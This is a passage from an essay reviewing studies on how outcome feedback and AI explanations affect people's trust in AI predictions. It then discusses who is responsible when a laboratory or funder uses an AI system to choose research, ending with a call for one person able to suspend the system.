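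Feedback on results may do more than explanations to make people trust an AI system. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) ran two online experiments, with 800 and 711 participants. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. They then saw an AI system's prediction and could revise their own. Some also saw which factors mattered most to the model in general, and others saw which mattered most to its prediction for that couple. In half of the conditions, participants learned afterwards what the couple had decided.

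The experiments measured trust by how far people moved toward the advice:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

Someone who moves from 40% to 50% after seeing an AI system's estimate of 60% gives that advice a weight of 0.5. In an example from Knowledge at Wharton, a person starts at 25%, sees an AI prediction of 50% and jumps to 75%. That is a weight of 2, more trust than the advice could justify.

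Explanations did not reliably increase trust. Feedback on results increased it more, and more consistently, but neither made people's predictions much more accurate. With feedback, some participants moved their predictions past the system's advice, and others moved theirs away from it. People who followed the system's prediction for one couple and did worse as a result trusted it less on the next.

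Only ten couples counted toward the results, after two for practice. That is far too few to separate skill from luck, yet people adjusted their trust after each outcome. A funder's staff would probably do the same after a few striking successes or failures, which is a good reason to set the caps and stopping rule before any results arrive.

An explanation can make people trust a prediction more without helping them judge whether it is right. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a set income. Adding written explanations to an AI's prediction didn't make them more accurate, but they followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Eye tracking in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported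 Nurse Scheduling* (2026) showed that explanations drew users' attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to check, which may be one reason for this.

The results were very different for logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people given AI explanations answered 72.5% correctly, compared with 48.5% for those given only the AI's answer and 60% for the AI alone. People given explanations still corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes. The results probably differ because readers can check each step of a logical argument but can't determine from an explanation whether a student passed.

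When the laboratory's system proposes an experiment, the staff can check a claim that nobody has tried it before or that it fits within the budget. They can't check a claim that the experiment is promising, so asking the system for facts would probably help them more than asking for its reasons.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, object to a common way of explaining AI decisions. They distinguish *interpretable* models, whose workings people can read, from *explainable* ones, which are opaque. The opaque model makes the decisions, and developers explain them by fitting a second, simpler model to its outputs. The simpler model can't match the original perfectly, or the original would be unnecessary.

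Babic and colleagues call what users gain from this kind of explanation "ersatz understanding". Tiny changes in the input can produce very different explanations. After a mistake, investigators may examine a reason that had nothing to do with the decision. If a simple model reproduces 95% of the rankings made by a system that chooses research, the other 5% may include the unusual picks that staff most want explained.

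Instead of requiring such explanations, Babic and colleagues want regulators to rely more on clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, which is close to London's position. They also suggest letting users change the inputs and see what happens. The laboratory could easily do this by rewriting a proposal's summary. If the proposal then jumps from fortieth place to first, the staff have learned without an explanation that the system responds to wording.

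They make an exception for decisions about fairness. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines, patients may be entitled to know the rules for allocating them, even if readable rules are less accurate. A public funder that rejects most of its applicants is in a similar position, but the laboratory isn't, because nobody has a right to have their experiment run. The funder could therefore prefer a lottery among fundable proposals, because every applicant can understand its rule, even if there is good evidence that an opaque system chooses well.

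### Who answers for the choice?

Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that reliability isn't enough for science. No scientist can check everything that colleagues contribute, so research depends on trust, which Koskinen distinguishes from mere reliance. A rope can fail a climber who relies on it, but only a person can betray someone's trust, because only a person can answer for what they did.

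Scientists already use instruments they don't understand. Koskinen defends the view that this is acceptable because someone else understands the instrument and takes responsibility for it. But many AI systems are too complex for anyone to understand fully, including their developers, so a scientist who depends on one has nobody to trust in this way. Durán and Formanek argue that tests and past successes can show a program to be reliable. Koskinen thinks this describes current practice well but leaves out responsibility.

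One possible safeguard is to make the people who adopt the system responsible for it. Koskinen considers a version of this in which a scientist and an AI system form one extended agent, with the human responsible for the whole. But taking responsibility seems to require being able to notice when something goes wrong. A scientist will notice if an image classifier labels a seagull as a toaster, but may miss an equally serious error that looks plausible.

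The reply is more convincing for research choices than for findings. Koskinen agrees with Duede that opacity does no harm when an AI system only suggests hypotheses and people justify them separately. Likewise, the laboratory's staff can answer for a finding they have tested themselves, no matter who or what chose the experiment.

Someone still has to be accountable for the money spent and the research left undone. The director can't explain why the system ranked one proposal above another, but can explain why the laboratory adopted the system, which outcomes its developers rewarded, how much it was allowed to spend and why nobody stopped it sooner. If the developer rewarded quick results and the system neglected slow projects, the people who accepted that goal are at fault, even though they didn't choose the projects.

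A rejected applicant may find this unsatisfactory, since their question is about their own proposal. Human panels can't always answer that question well either. Many researchers interviewed about the Austrian program thought that competitive funding already contains "hidden randomness", caused by things like small differences between reviewers and the dynamics of a panel. Still, an applicant can ask a panel member to defend a judgment, and the panel member can admit a mistake.

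Accepting responsibility also requires the power to act. The funder should name one person who can suspend the system, see the whole record and refuse an update. If the developer can replace the model without telling that person, the person can't be sure which system made the choices they accepted responsibility for.
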